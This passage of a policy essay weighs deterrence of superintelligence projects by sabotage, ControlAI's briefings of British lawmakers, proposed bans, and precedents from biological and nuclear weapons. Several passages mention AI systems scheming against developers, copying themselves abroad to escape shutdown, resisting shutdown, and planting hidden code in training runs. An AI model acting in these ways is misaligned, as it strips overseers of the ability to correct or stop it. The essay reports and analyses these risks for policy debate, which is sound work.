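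The builder might then bury its computers or scatter them over many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja count the time and money this would take as a success for MAIM, because the builder could not spend them on the race. Mazarr recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening AI infrastructure, on the grounds that no state starts a war over targets it cannot destroy. But computers that a foreign power cannot knock out may also be harder for the builder to shut down. Neither side of the debate discusses this drawback, which matters to a government worried about its own system.

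### Whether anyone would dare

A rival able to sabotage a project might still hold back for fear of retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If such threats work, as Hendrycks and Khoja believe, they may also protect American data centres from the sabotage that MAIM depends on. In a reply to a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a commenter who is apparently a co-author of the MAIM paper concedes that a state could threaten all-out retaliation and calls this "plausible though destabilizing".

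Mowshowitz adds that states have a poor record of stopping dangerous programmes in time. North Korea built nuclear weapons after betting correctly that nobody would do enough to prevent it, and a bomb is much easier to recognise than a superintelligence. Even a real threat could fail if the builder did not believe it. For MAIM to work, the builder must believe that some rival takes superintelligence seriously, that the rival will act, and that its action will either succeed or lead to total war.

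Hendrycks and Khoja trust the security services to take the matter seriously. Even in quiet times, their job is to spy on rival technology and prepare to disrupt it, and many American analysts already know the arguments about superintelligence. Norms can also change. Mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. So someone will probably prepare the attacks, but political leaders would decide whether to launch one, and they would have to risk war based on a forecast.

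Rehman and his colleagues also object that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance is the coercion and that sabotage is self-defence. Other countries might find an attack easier to accept if it enforced a rule they had agreed to. In 2023, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a data centre that broke it.

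### Whether the builder would give way

The RAND critics argue that a determined state may as well continue its project, since stopping would lose it the project just as sabotage would. Abecassis similarly argues that a state hoping for permanent security will not give up that hope to avoid a delay. He distinguishes deterrence by denial, which persuades a state that it will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens to make it suffer even if it succeeds. If sabotage cannot guarantee failure, rivals would have to threaten punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, and those are more likely to lead to war.

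Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they do not believe a state would continue regardless of the consequences if it expected rivals to keep escalating. Even if one did, they think MAIM would help, because a threat aimed specifically at recursion might push the builder towards slower methods. This second claim is more modest than one would expect from the name "mutual assured AI malfunction", since superintelligence might still arrive, but later and by a safer route.

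A government might also plan around the threat. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a design for a US-led project, recommends preparing for a nuclear-armed adversary to threaten strikes, including nuclear ones, as the project nears a decisive advantage. It recommends plans about as detailed as the one the United States kept for nuclear war from 1961 to 2003. Those plans might well lead to a negotiated halt, but a government that drew them up would be starting the project knowing about the threat.

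Delaney estimates about a 70 per cent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 per cent chance that it will then attack effectively, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States will then back down. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent. These are one analyst's judgements, and he counts an attack as effective if it delays American AI by at least six months. Because his figure covers only cases in which China attacks, it leaves out those in which the threat alone deters the United States from racing.

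### Whether rivals would spare a state that held back

The states must also make promises that the other side can believe. An American pledge to respect China's sovereignty would be hard to enforce once the United States had a superintelligence, because China could no longer punish it for breaking the pledge. Delaney suggests that the United States could build the pledge into the AI, which would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block any new system without the same rule. He doubts that the United States would accept such a strict limit. The idea also assumes that engineers can make a superintelligence follow rules, and the advocates of restraint worry that they can't.

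Mazarr proposes that the two countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI at all. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, strong in some fields and weak in others, so there would be no single moment when anyone could dominate. He also recommends better intelligence gathering, continued investment in AI, and broad preparations for accidents and attacks. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise proposes making the country more resilient to whatever course AI takes, without trying to win the race or slow it.

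If Mazarr is right that AI progress will be gradual, rivals have little reason to sabotage one another and less reason to race. If he is wrong, a state that has promised not to interfere can only hope that its rival keeps control of an AI that is recursively improving itself. His strategy includes work on controlling AI, but it puts no foreign pressure on a builder that neglects this work.

### Has any government adopted it?

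*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by MAIM's proponents, said the world "may soon enter" such a standoff, implying that it had not yet. Abecassis asked in April 2025 why states were not already going beyond export controls and using threats or sabotage to stop AI progress. Mazarr, writing after Hendrycks and Khoja's reply of September 2025, wrote that neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to be thinking in MAIM's terms. American officials assumed they could stay ahead, while most accounts of Chinese thinking described a gradual competition in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model.

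Hendrycks and Khoja name no government that has declared a recursion to be a red line. Some state may have secret plans to attack data centres, as Mowshowitz presumes, but these would not amount to adopting MAIM, because a threat cannot deter a government that does not know about it.

The precedents in this debate, such as Stuxnet and North Korea's bomb, come from other technologies. An attack on a data centre would be evidence for MAIM only if the attacker was trying to stop an AI project and the builder slowed down as a result. A country at war might bomb a data centre because the enemy's army or banks used it. This would show that data centres are vulnerable, but not that a state at peace would risk war to prevent superintelligence. Delaney thinks attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan. In that case,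 it would be especially hard to tell whether an attack was meant to stop an AI project or to help win the war.

### What fear of losing control adds

If leaders on both sides feared only a superintelligence that the other side controlled, MAIM could still work, because the prospect of domination is reason enough for sabotage. But the motive would be fragile. China might lose interest in sabotage if its leaders expected their nuclear deterrent to survive, or if they expected to stay close behind by stealing American models. Each side would also want to continue its own project while stopping the other's, so sabotage would become another way to compete in the race.

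Fear that the builder will lose control of a superintelligence gives rivals a stronger motive for sabotage. Stealing the system would only give them a second uncontrollable one, and neither a nuclear deterrent nor the builder's good intentions would offer much protection against the first. The same fear makes mutual restraint more believable. Delaney argues that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably be willing to limit its own AI in return for an American slowdown. That is plausible if China fears the technology, but if it fears only the United States, it might use the delay to get ahead.

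A builder's fear of losing control of its own system also affects how easily it is deterred. A government might see a 40 per cent chance of getting its project past the saboteurs. If it is sure its engineers can control the result, it sees a 40 per cent chance of winning. If it thinks they have only an even chance of controlling it, it sees a 20 per cent chance of winning and a 20 per cent chance of building something it cannot stop. In the second case, a much weaker threat of sabotage might deter it.

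*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that a shared danger alone restrains anyone. In the model, two players compete to deploy AGI, the winner takes nearly everything, and a failure ruins both. A player that waits is still in danger because its rival will deploy instead. The risk of catastrophe is therefore the same either way, so it doesn't affect the player's choice, however bad the catastrophe would be. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of conditions in which players rush ahead even though the venture is a bad bet. A worse catastrophe widens this region because it makes the bet worse without slowing anyone down.

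The result resembles that of the earlier example, in which the risk stayed at 15 per cent however many states raced. It depends on each player assuming that the other will deploy. A state that can reliably sabotage its rival has another option besides causing a catastrophe or waiting for another state to cause one. Fear did not slow Tan's players, but it would give such a state a reason to stop its rival, which can restrain even a builder that is not afraid. Tan also finds that a penalty falling only on the player that deploys would close the region if it were twice as large as the loss from ruin. Losing a data centre is a smaller loss than that, so sabotage would have to make success unlikely as well as damage the builder's property.

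A saboteur that fears loss of control has a harder task than one that fears domination, which may only need a delay long enough to catch up. Delay makes an uncontrollable machine less likely only if someone uses the time to learn how to control one. The saboteur must also choose its methods carefully. Delaney mentions planting hidden code in an American training run so that the United States could not trust its own models. That might discourage generals from relying on the system, but it could also make the system harder to control. Cutting the power would be safer, though harder to hide and more likely to start a war.

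## How do advocates put the case to officials?

Deterrence and restraint cannot work until the people in charge take superintelligence seriously, and most legislators know little about it. ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, tries to reach them one at a time. Its staff started in Britain in autumn 2024, with no contacts in Parliament, and have since taken their case to Canada, Germany and the United States.

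### Meetings and signatures

Nearly all the figures on this campaign come from ControlAI. Leticia García Martínez, who leads its work with British parliamentarians, had briefed more than 70 of them by mid-May 2025. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she writes that one in three of the lawmakers her team met agreed to support the campaign publicly. Her sequel, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, covers over 150 meetings up to February 2026, 140 of them first briefings. Parliamentarians attended 126 of those and sent only staff to the other 14. About 42 per cent of the briefings were for MPs, 35 per cent for members of the House of Lords and 22 per cent for members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

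By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed the campaign statement, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an analysis that draws on ControlAI's data. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, so roughly 7 per cent of MPs had signed. ControlAI lists a former minister for AI, Viscount Camrose, among the supporters. It has briefed many more lawmakers, whether or not they signed. By March 2026 the total was 279, along with more than 90 US congressional offices, its founder, Andrea Miotti, writes in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026).

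The statement opens with the extinction warning that AI scientists and company heads signed in 2023. It praises specialised AI for its benefits to science and medicine, then says superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It ends with a call for Britain to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

The text does not mention loss of control, so a signatory might be thinking of a foreign dictator or a terrorist. It asks only for regulation that the government had already promised, not for a ban. A backbencher also risks very little by signing, and MPs who accept a meeting are probably more open to the idea than those who ignore the email. Still, the first few MPs and staffers to whom ControlAI showed the text all predicted, wrongly, that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

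A later letter is better evidence of support for a ban. On 11 September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back a ban on superintelligence in Britain and pursue an international agreement, as Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. Almost as many people at Westminster signed this letter as had signed the milder statement by May.

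### What happens in a briefing

García Martínez allows about 45 minutes for each meeting and usually brings a colleague. She estimates that 80 to 85 per cent of the parliamentarians she had met by May 2025 were only somewhat familiar with AI. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was good only for mediocre chicken recipes.

She begins by handing the parliamentarian the 2023 warning that AI might cause extinction and letting them read the names, which include Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If she made the claim herself, she would have to prove it to someone who has never heard of her. She then explains what could have worried the signatories. AI is "grown, not built", she says, because developers train a system on data without writing its behaviour line by line, and they understand little of what goes on inside it. She raises loss of control only after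 that, citing experiments in which models schemed against their developers. She also quotes Peter Kyle, a British cabinet minister, who told the Munich Security Conference in 2025 that losing control of AGI "would be catastrophic".

Citing famous names gets a busy person's attention efficiently, but it hides how far experts disagree. A legislator who relies on such names may also change sides when equally famous people argue the opposite.

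García Martínez reports that parliamentarians often suspect company heads of exaggerating the danger to attract investors. In reply, she points to Hinton, who left Google to speak freely, and to employees who were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares. One parliamentarian assured her that a company's board would stop a dangerous project, and she suggests responding to this objection by asking whether boards always prevent harm. Another interrupted to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?", and since then she has brought up practical steps much earlier. She found that a lawmaker's background mattered more than their party. She advises against changing the message to suit the audience, because people compare what they were told and trust is hard to win back.

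Support grew slowly at first, but once 40 or 50 parliamentarians had signed, they began introducing colleagues, and each new signature took less work. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails to lawmakers, but *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* attributes only about five to ten signatures to them. If signatories persuaded their colleagues, the later signatures may reflect trust between politicians more than the strength of the argument.

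Advocates can also brief officials through a tabletop exercise, in which the officials play ministers or generals and a referee tells them the result of each decision. A player who orders a shutdown and learns that the system has already copied itself abroad may remember that longer than a talk. But the designers decide whether the system escapes, so an exercise cannot show that a real system would. Officials may also draw a lesson the advocates did not intend, such as that they should sabotage a rival and carry on, as players commonly did in the exercises Abecassis described.

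### "Your country" or "humanity"

Most advocates appeal to both the state's own security and the safety of humanity. Lord Fairfax opened a Lords debate on 8 January 2026 by asking ministers to protect "the UK and humanity", according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes parliamentary proceedings. The site also has a second debate from three weeks later, in which Lord Hunt, who thanked ControlAI for its support, made a case closer to the own-security argument. He accepted that the great powers want AI for military advantage, but warned that they might lose control of their critical infrastructure and military systems, which he said was in no nation's interest.

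In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary published by the London defence think tank RUSI, former defence secretary Des Browne urges the government to treat superintelligence as an unprecedented security threat. He argues that a nuclear weapon is an instrument, whereas a superintelligence could improve itself, copy itself and resist shutdown, so its makers would be giving up control of the weapon "to the weapon itself". He also recalls the fear that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. Scientists calculated that the risk was negligible, but nobody has done such a calculation for superintelligence. The lack of one supports his view that nobody can rule out the danger, but gives less support to his claim that people would have "no means" of controlling such a system.

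Security language appeals to advocates because it may change what a government is willing to do. The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026) argues that once AI safety becomes a security matter, policymakers will trust voluntary promises less and accept restrictions that harm the economy. But treating AI safety as a security matter does not determine whether the government restricts anything, or what it restricts.

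Britain is also an odd place to argue that an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten the state that builds it. Luciana Berger, the peer leading the campaign for official recognition of the threat, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that Britain was "completely reliant on American and Chinese AI models". Google DeepMind is based in London, but a superintelligence that escapes control is more likely to have been built by the United States or China. A British ban would therefore protect Britain mainly by persuading other countries to follow, and Britain would give up much less by adopting one than the United States would. British support is therefore weak evidence that the argument would persuade a government that might build superintelligence first.

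Berger wants large investments in British AI and official recognition of the threat. The two are compatible if the money goes to narrower systems, but a minister could fund British AI without recognising the threat.

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on behalf of people in general, not any one country. It says the ban should stay until there is public support and scientific consensus on safety. Browne signed it along with more than 800 other prominent people, including Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser. Their support makes it harder to dismiss the call as naive about defence, but their signatures don't show whether they acted out of concern for humanity, their country or both.

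### Loss of control alone, or with misuse and China

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, came close to arguing purely from the state's own security when he introduced a bill against superintelligence on 8 September 2026. He told the Commons that such a system would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres, under no one's command", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. His argument did not depend on a foreign enemy. He also called on colleagues to "take back control", the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union.

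ControlAI's message to Americans is more mixed. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour call superintelligence an "enemy from within" that might seize power from the US government. They also warn that AI companies might seize power, that AI could help terrorists make biological weapons, and that American labs leak their work to China through published papers, weak security and departing employees.

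An official who doubts one of these dangers may believe another, so a broad case persuades more people. But the dangers do not all have the same remedy. An official alarmed mainly by leaks could require security clearances, lock down the laboratories and keep building, which is close to what Aschenbrenner recommended in order to win the race. A briefer who wants restraint therefore has to explain why even a well-guarded American superintelligence would endanger America, and the only dangers that support that argument are loss of control and a seizure of power at home.

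### A ban or something smaller

ControlAI drafted Sobel's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, whose first purpose is to prevent the development of superintelligence "within the United Kingdom". The bill would make such development a crime, punishable by large fines or imprisonment, and oblige the government to seek a global ban. It covers systems that could seriously damage British security because they can circumvent or disable the relevant human authorities, which is a fair legal description of loss of control.

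The bill US Senator Bernie Sanders introduced two weeks later uses the other frame. It covers AI that surpasses people in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that Sanders had also planned a bipartisan briefing for lawmakers that month.

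Both definitions depend on what a system could do, so a regulator would have to predict whether an unfinished system could cause a disaster. Tegmark's proposal for tool AI has the same weakness. The drafters try to avoid this problem by also restricting the steps that lead to superintelligence. The American bill, for instance, would pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations until a new department had safety rules in place.

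Leahy and Alfour distinguish superintelligence from its "precursors", such as chips, data centres and today's models. They think a country should ban superintelligence even if no other country does, because it loses nothing by giving up a machine that might overthrow it. Precursors also support the economy and the armed forces, so Leahy and Alfour would restrict them only through agreements that take effect once enough countries have joined. This makes sense in a trust dilemma, since no country has to restrict itself before the others do. They would enforce the agreements with inspections and sanctions, and they say countries have a "legitimate right to self-defense" against a state that pursues superintelligence. That comes close to the threat behind MAIM and has the same problem, which is that it's hard to agree where ordinary progress ends.

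In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a detailed international agreement, to be led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of AI training, track advanced chips and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer. A diplomat could use the draft as a starting point for negotiations, but it is less useful to a backbencher looking for immediate steps to take.

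ControlAI also has a smaller request for that audience. Sobel proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order British data centres to shut down in an emergency. More than ten MPs from several parties supported it, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. A minister can justify such a power by pointing to ordinary cyberattacks, without taking any view on superintelligence. But the power would not stop anyone from building a superintelligence, and it would help only if someone noticed the problem before the system had spread to data centres in other countries. García Martínez advises deciding early which parts of a policy are essential and compromising on the rest. ControlAI considers a ban essential, and a kill switch alone does not provide one.

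Most of the Lords who debated a moratorium in January were worried about the danger, but several still opposed a moratorium. Lord Tarassenko thought it would be unenforceable. Baroness Neville-Jones wanted one but saw no chance of it while Donald Trump was president. Lord Markham called a risk of around 10 per cent significant but was more afraid that North Korea or al-Qaeda would build superintelligence first while Britain held itself back.

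Hunt had asked for an international agreement, so Markham's objection applies better to the national bans that Browne and Sobel want as a first step. Markham also assumed that superintelligence takes far fewer resources than a bomb and is easier to hide, which is hard to reconcile with data centres that cost billions. But his remark about al-Qaeda shows a difficulty that briefers face. He accepted that control might fail, but still described the race as one that somebody wins. If nobody could control a superintelligence, al-Qaeda would gain nothing by building one.

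### Testing the message

ControlAI's results cannot show whether national security persuades officials better than an appeal to humanity does, because the campaign statement that signatories endorsed contains both. The organisation also commissioned polling from YouGov, in which 79 per cent of the British public supported a UK regulator for AI and 87 per cent wanted developers to prove that their systems are safe before release. These questions measured support for regulation without comparing the arguments for it.

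A proper test would give randomly chosen officials different versions of the same briefing, one about the country and one about humanity, and then ask each group to take a political risk, such as voting against the party line. An experiment on the public would be easier to run but a poor substitute, because a survey respondent gives up nothing by favouring a ban, while a minister would have to answer for lost investment and explain to allies why Britain had moved first. Officials have also read years of intelligence reports about rivals. The word "security" may make a voter think of safety and a defence official think of China, so the same message could have opposite effects on them.

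García Martínez relies on experience instead, but weighs it carefully. When someone tells her that an argument does not work, she asks how many people the advice is based on, and she wants a great deal of evidence before dropping a message she cares about. So she kept using the word "extinction" after the first few staffers disliked it. The same habit could lead her to keep using a message that really was failing.

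### Britain's response

In late 2025 a member of the Lords asked what powers the government was considering over superintelligent AI that threatens national security. Baroness Lloyd, a technology minister, replied in November that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" and named no new powers. The Commons received a reply in almost the same words three weeks later. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records both replies.

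In the January debate Lloyd agreed that AI must remain "secure and controllable". She cited the work of the AI Security Institute, a government body that had tested more than 30 models and supports a £15 million fund for research on aligning AI with human values. She also said that Britain's resilience depends on being competitive in AI. By June 2026 a minister was answering a question about AI and national security by citing £1.6 billion of investment in British AI and the institute's early access to two of Anthropic's models, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ministers had adopted the language of security quite readily and used it to support building more AI.

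The government rejected Sobel's bill in September, saying it was not the right approach, and backbenchers' bills rarely become law without government support. Parliament showed more interest in a smaller power, a "power to stop". In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of such a power among the gaps in British law.

Burnham changed the government's tone on 30 November 2026, when he told a committee of MPs that the AI Security Institute believed, without being certain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). He thought AI that improves itself without human involvement had come much closer in recent months. He promised to chair a new cabinet committee on AI and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency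 to seek a "Manchester Compact". According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he wants countries to agree that people should be able to step in when AI goes wrong, developers should report risks and incidents, independent experts should check their work, and AI should serve the public.

Burnham treats loss of control as a danger to Britain as well as to everyone else, but he has not limited what British developers may build. He did take up one request in the September letter, to use the G20 presidency for an international agreement, though his is about keeping control of advanced AI and the one proposed in the letter was about preventing superintelligence.

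It is unclear how much credit ControlAI deserves for this. Its staff had briefed the prime minister's office by May 2026, but Burnham cited the AI Security Institute and his conversations with leaders of AI laboratories. He spoke after a summer in which AI agents had escaped, and within days of a cyberattack on Britain's welfare department that he said AI tools had enabled. Many of the companies he wants to hold to these standards are American, and Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

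## Have governments given up weapons because they endangered themselves?

The kind of ban the MPs asked Burnham to back has a precedent. The United States once gave up a whole class of weapons, partly because nobody could control their effects. Warnings that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and that a nuclear war might freeze the country that started it, had much less effect.

### Biological weapons

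On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would never use biological weapons, would destroy its stocks and would limit its biological research to defence. He said the weapons had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. In February 1970, he extended the ban to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. He did not wait for the Soviet Union to do the same, which makes his decision the closest precedent for Leahy and Alfour's proposal that a country should ban superintelligence even if no other country does.

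The danger was only one of his reasons. After a six-month review of the programme, officials had concluded that it gave the United States no compelling military advantage. The two reasons overlap, because a general who cannot predict where a disease will spread cannot plan a campaign around it. They are still separate reasons, because anthrax, which the United States had stockpiled, rarely spreads from person to person and so was much less likely to infect the side that used it.

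Nixon's government may also have played down what the weapons could do. *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a book on the American programme, points out that secret field trials had shown the weapons could kill on a huge scale. The reviewer finds it plausible that American planners feared a "poor man's atomic bomb" in the hands of hostile countries, and that Nixon wanted to persuade those countries that biological weapons were not worth the effort. The United States had a large nuclear arsenal, so it had much to gain from discouraging a cheap substitute. The reviewer thinks the Vietnam War probably mattered too, because the United States was heavily criticised for spraying toxic herbicides there. Giving up biological weapons answered some of the critics and let the military keep its herbicides.

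In 1972, the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, promising not to develop or keep such weapons. The convention does not provide for routine inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing. Ken Alibek, one of the programme's leaders, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement that the United States was giving up its biological weapons, so American restraint could hardly have encouraged Soviet restraint.

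In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat and continued its biological weapons programme, which Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged only in 1992. Soviet leaders had clear evidence that their weapon could kill their own citizens, but the accident was small enough for them to survive and hide. This is a reason to doubt that a serious AI accident would make a government stop.

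### The first atomic test

In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. If each fusion released enough heat to cause more, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Arthur Compton would rather have accepted Nazi slavery than risk ending humanity, and he reportedly told Robert Oppenheimer that all work on the bomb should stop if there was even the slightest chance of such a reaction.

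The Germans had a similar worry. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a recollection that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" that the earth under his rule might become a glowing star. But Germany had mostly given up on a bomb by 1942 for practical reasons, so its restraint is weak evidence of how fear affects governments.

A fire spreads only if it produces heat faster than it loses it, so the American physicists compared the heat that fusing nitrogen would produce with the heat it would lose. In air hot enough for nitrogen to fuse, electrons give off a lot of radiation, and most of it escapes because air is transparent. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the calculation in an August 1946 report. When they were unsure of a number, they chose the most dangerous plausible value, assuming for instance that nitrogen nuclei would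 react whenever they collided. Even so, they found that heat would be lost faster than it was produced at every temperature.

They found it "disquieting" that the safety margin shrank as the air got hotter. But heating a ball of air just over 100 metres across to the most worrying temperature would have taken the complete fission of about a thousand tonnes of bomb material, and the first bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. They still called for further work, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory basis in experiments. The United States had already exploded five bombs by then.

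The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton years later, reported that he would have stopped if the chance of disaster had been greater than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. The 1946 report gives no such probability. According to Inside Science, Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, said in 1991 that they knew before the test that ignition was impossible. Perhaps, then, nobody ever applied Compton's limit. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, found no evidence that the scientists had raised the risk with the government's civilian leaders.

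The median estimate in the AI Impacts survey, 10 per cent, is more than 30,000 times Compton's supposed limit, but the difference in method matters more. The physicists understood the forces between nuclei well enough to assume the worst about every uncertain number and still show that the fire would go out. The same method offers no reassurance about a superintelligence, because the worst assumption is that it would try to escape and could succeed. That the scare over the atomic test proved groundless is therefore no reason for officials to dismiss the risk from superintelligence.

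### An attack that defeats the attacker

By 1983, the United States and the Soviet Union had built about 50,000 nuclear weapons between them. According to GAO, the agency that audits the government for Congress, neither of the two standard reference works on nuclear war from the 1970s had dealt substantively with long-term environmental effects. That year, five American scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, calculated that smoke from burning cities and dust from ground explosions could block sunlight across the Northern Hemisphere. The land would freeze for months and crops would fail, an effect they called nuclear winter.

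Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, an essay for the journal Foreign Affairs, drew out what this meant for strategy:

1. Severe climatic effects might begin at very roughly 500 to 2,000 warheads.
2. A convincing first strike would need 2,200 to 4,500 warheads, because the attacker would have to aim two or three at each missile silo, airfield and command post.
3. The attacker would therefore probably cause a nuclear winter even if its victim did "not lift a finger to retaliate".

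The attacker's victory might last about ten days before the wind carried the cold and darkness to its own country. Sagan called such an attack "tantamount to national suicide". No earlier argument about nuclear weapons is closer to the own-security argument.

His conclusion depends on a rough threshold and on where the warheads explode. A few hundred explosions over cities might be enough, but he estimated that it would take 2,000 to 3,000 large explosions at missile silos. He argued that many military targets are so close to cities or forests that even an attack on weapons alone would start large fires.

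*Nuclear Winter* (1985), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, attacked the theory and complained that the theory's promoters had paid for and launched a publicity campaign before the scientific paper came out. Sagan's essay says that almost 100 scientists had discussed the findings at a conference six months before the public announcement. The order of events made the warning easier to dismiss as politics, though it has no bearing on whether the physics was right.

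### What the Pentagon concluded

Congress required the Pentagon to report on the finding. In *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (1985), Caspar Weinberger, President Reagan's secretary of defense, accepted the basic mechanism but not the numbers. He pointed out that Sagan's group had modelled the atmosphere as a single column of air and left out the oceans, which would keep coasts warmer. He also cited a study of 3,500 hypothetical targets in wild country, which found 30 times less smoke in July, and almost 300 times less in January, than Sagan's group had assumed for such fires. But that study concerned forests and grassland, and Sagan's most alarming result came from burning cities.

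Pentagon advisers thought the evidence ruled out neither months of freezing nor a complete absence of long-term effects. The National Academy of Sciences also stressed the uncertainty but saw a "clear possibility" of severe effects. Government scientists did not treat the idea as a hoax. Scientists at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory wrote in a 1983 study, which the National Security Archive has published, that a nuclear exchange could "dramatically affect" the temperature of the atmosphere.

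Weinberger concluded that the possibility of a nuclear winter made preventing nuclear war even more important, and that the government's existing policies were the way to do it. He said it made modernising American weapons more urgent, because more accurate warheads could be smaller and start fewer fires. He also argued that even a simple missile defence might protect the climate better than any arms cuts the Soviet Union was likely to accept soon. By his own account, the government had adopted these policies before anyone was investigating nuclear winter.

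Sagan told Congress that he would have given the report a D, or at best a C minus, if a student had written it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on ‘Nuclear Winter’ Study*. He complained that the Pentagon had justified its policy instead of reappraising it. Consultants hired by the Pentagon's own Defense Nuclear Agency were less complacent about civil defence. *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*, also in the Los Angeles Times, quotes their warning that moving people from cities to the countryside "would not necessarily enhance long-term prospects for survival". But the agency in charge of civil defence thought it impractical to change its policies until the science was clearer.

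Weinberger thus treated nuclear winter as a possible danger to his own country but did not restrain the country because of it. He had a good reason for not relying on it to prevent a Soviet attack. Some people argued that fear of nuclear winter would deter Soviet leaders by itself, so the United States could relax. He replied that Americans could not know whether those leaders believed in the danger, or whether they expected it to follow from every kind of attack. An American official can say the same about Chinese leaders and the danger of losing control of a superintelligence.

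Sagan had foreseen that governments could also respond by making the weapons safer for the side that used them. Small, accurate warheads that burrow into the ground before exploding would destroy missile silos without causing a nuclear winter. He called them "the perfect post-TTAPS first-strike weapon" (TTAPS was his group's initials) because they would remove the attacker's reason to hold back. Weinberger listed burrowing warheads among the technical developments that might help. A government that fears losing control of a superintelligence could likewise pay for better safeguards and continue development. If the safeguards looked good enough, it would be more willing to race.

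### The Soviet response

Sagan thanked Soviet scientists for independently confirming the danger of nuclear winter, but Weinberger denied that they had. He wrote that they had put American worst-case estimates into an obsolete American model, exaggerated the results in public while admitting this in private, and ignored requests for data from Soviet nuclear tests and large fires. He thought Moscow was using nuclear winter as propaganda. Weinberger was not a neutral observer, but if he was right, a government can promote a warning abroad without acting on it itself.

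Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power the same month as Weinberger's report, said in 2000 that the models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. NTI's *When the People's Astronomer Risked his Reputation* credits Sagan, whose article in Parade magazine reached 10 million Americans, with changing the debate about whether anyone could win a nuclear war. NTI campaigns to reduce nuclear dangers, and its claim is about public debate, not treaties.

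The treaties suggest that the climate models had a limited effect. In 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their long-range nuclear forces, but each could still keep 6,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules, three times the top of Sagan's range. Leaders who mainly wanted to make nuclear winter impossible would have had to cut much further. Gorbachev also had economic and political reasons to end the arms race, so his later recollection cannot show how much the models mattered.

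### When the danger was enough

Nixon gave up biological weapons that his advisers thought the country could do without, while Weinberger kept nuclear weapons that he considered essential. Superintelligence looks much more like nuclear weapons in this respect, since the case for racing to build it assumes that it would be decisive. Advocates of restraint might do better to compare it to a disease that no general can aim, because an uncontrolled superintelligence would give its builder no military advantage. But an official can hope that engineers will solve the control problem, whereas nobody expected to make a germ that infected only the enemy.

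Nixon could also still threaten nuclear retaliation if the Soviet Union cheated. A state that gave up superintelligence would have its existing forces and narrower kinds of AI. These would be enough as long as its rivals gave up superintelligence too, but they might not be enough against a rival that secretly built one and kept control of it. Verification therefore matters far more here than it did for Nixon, who could act without it.

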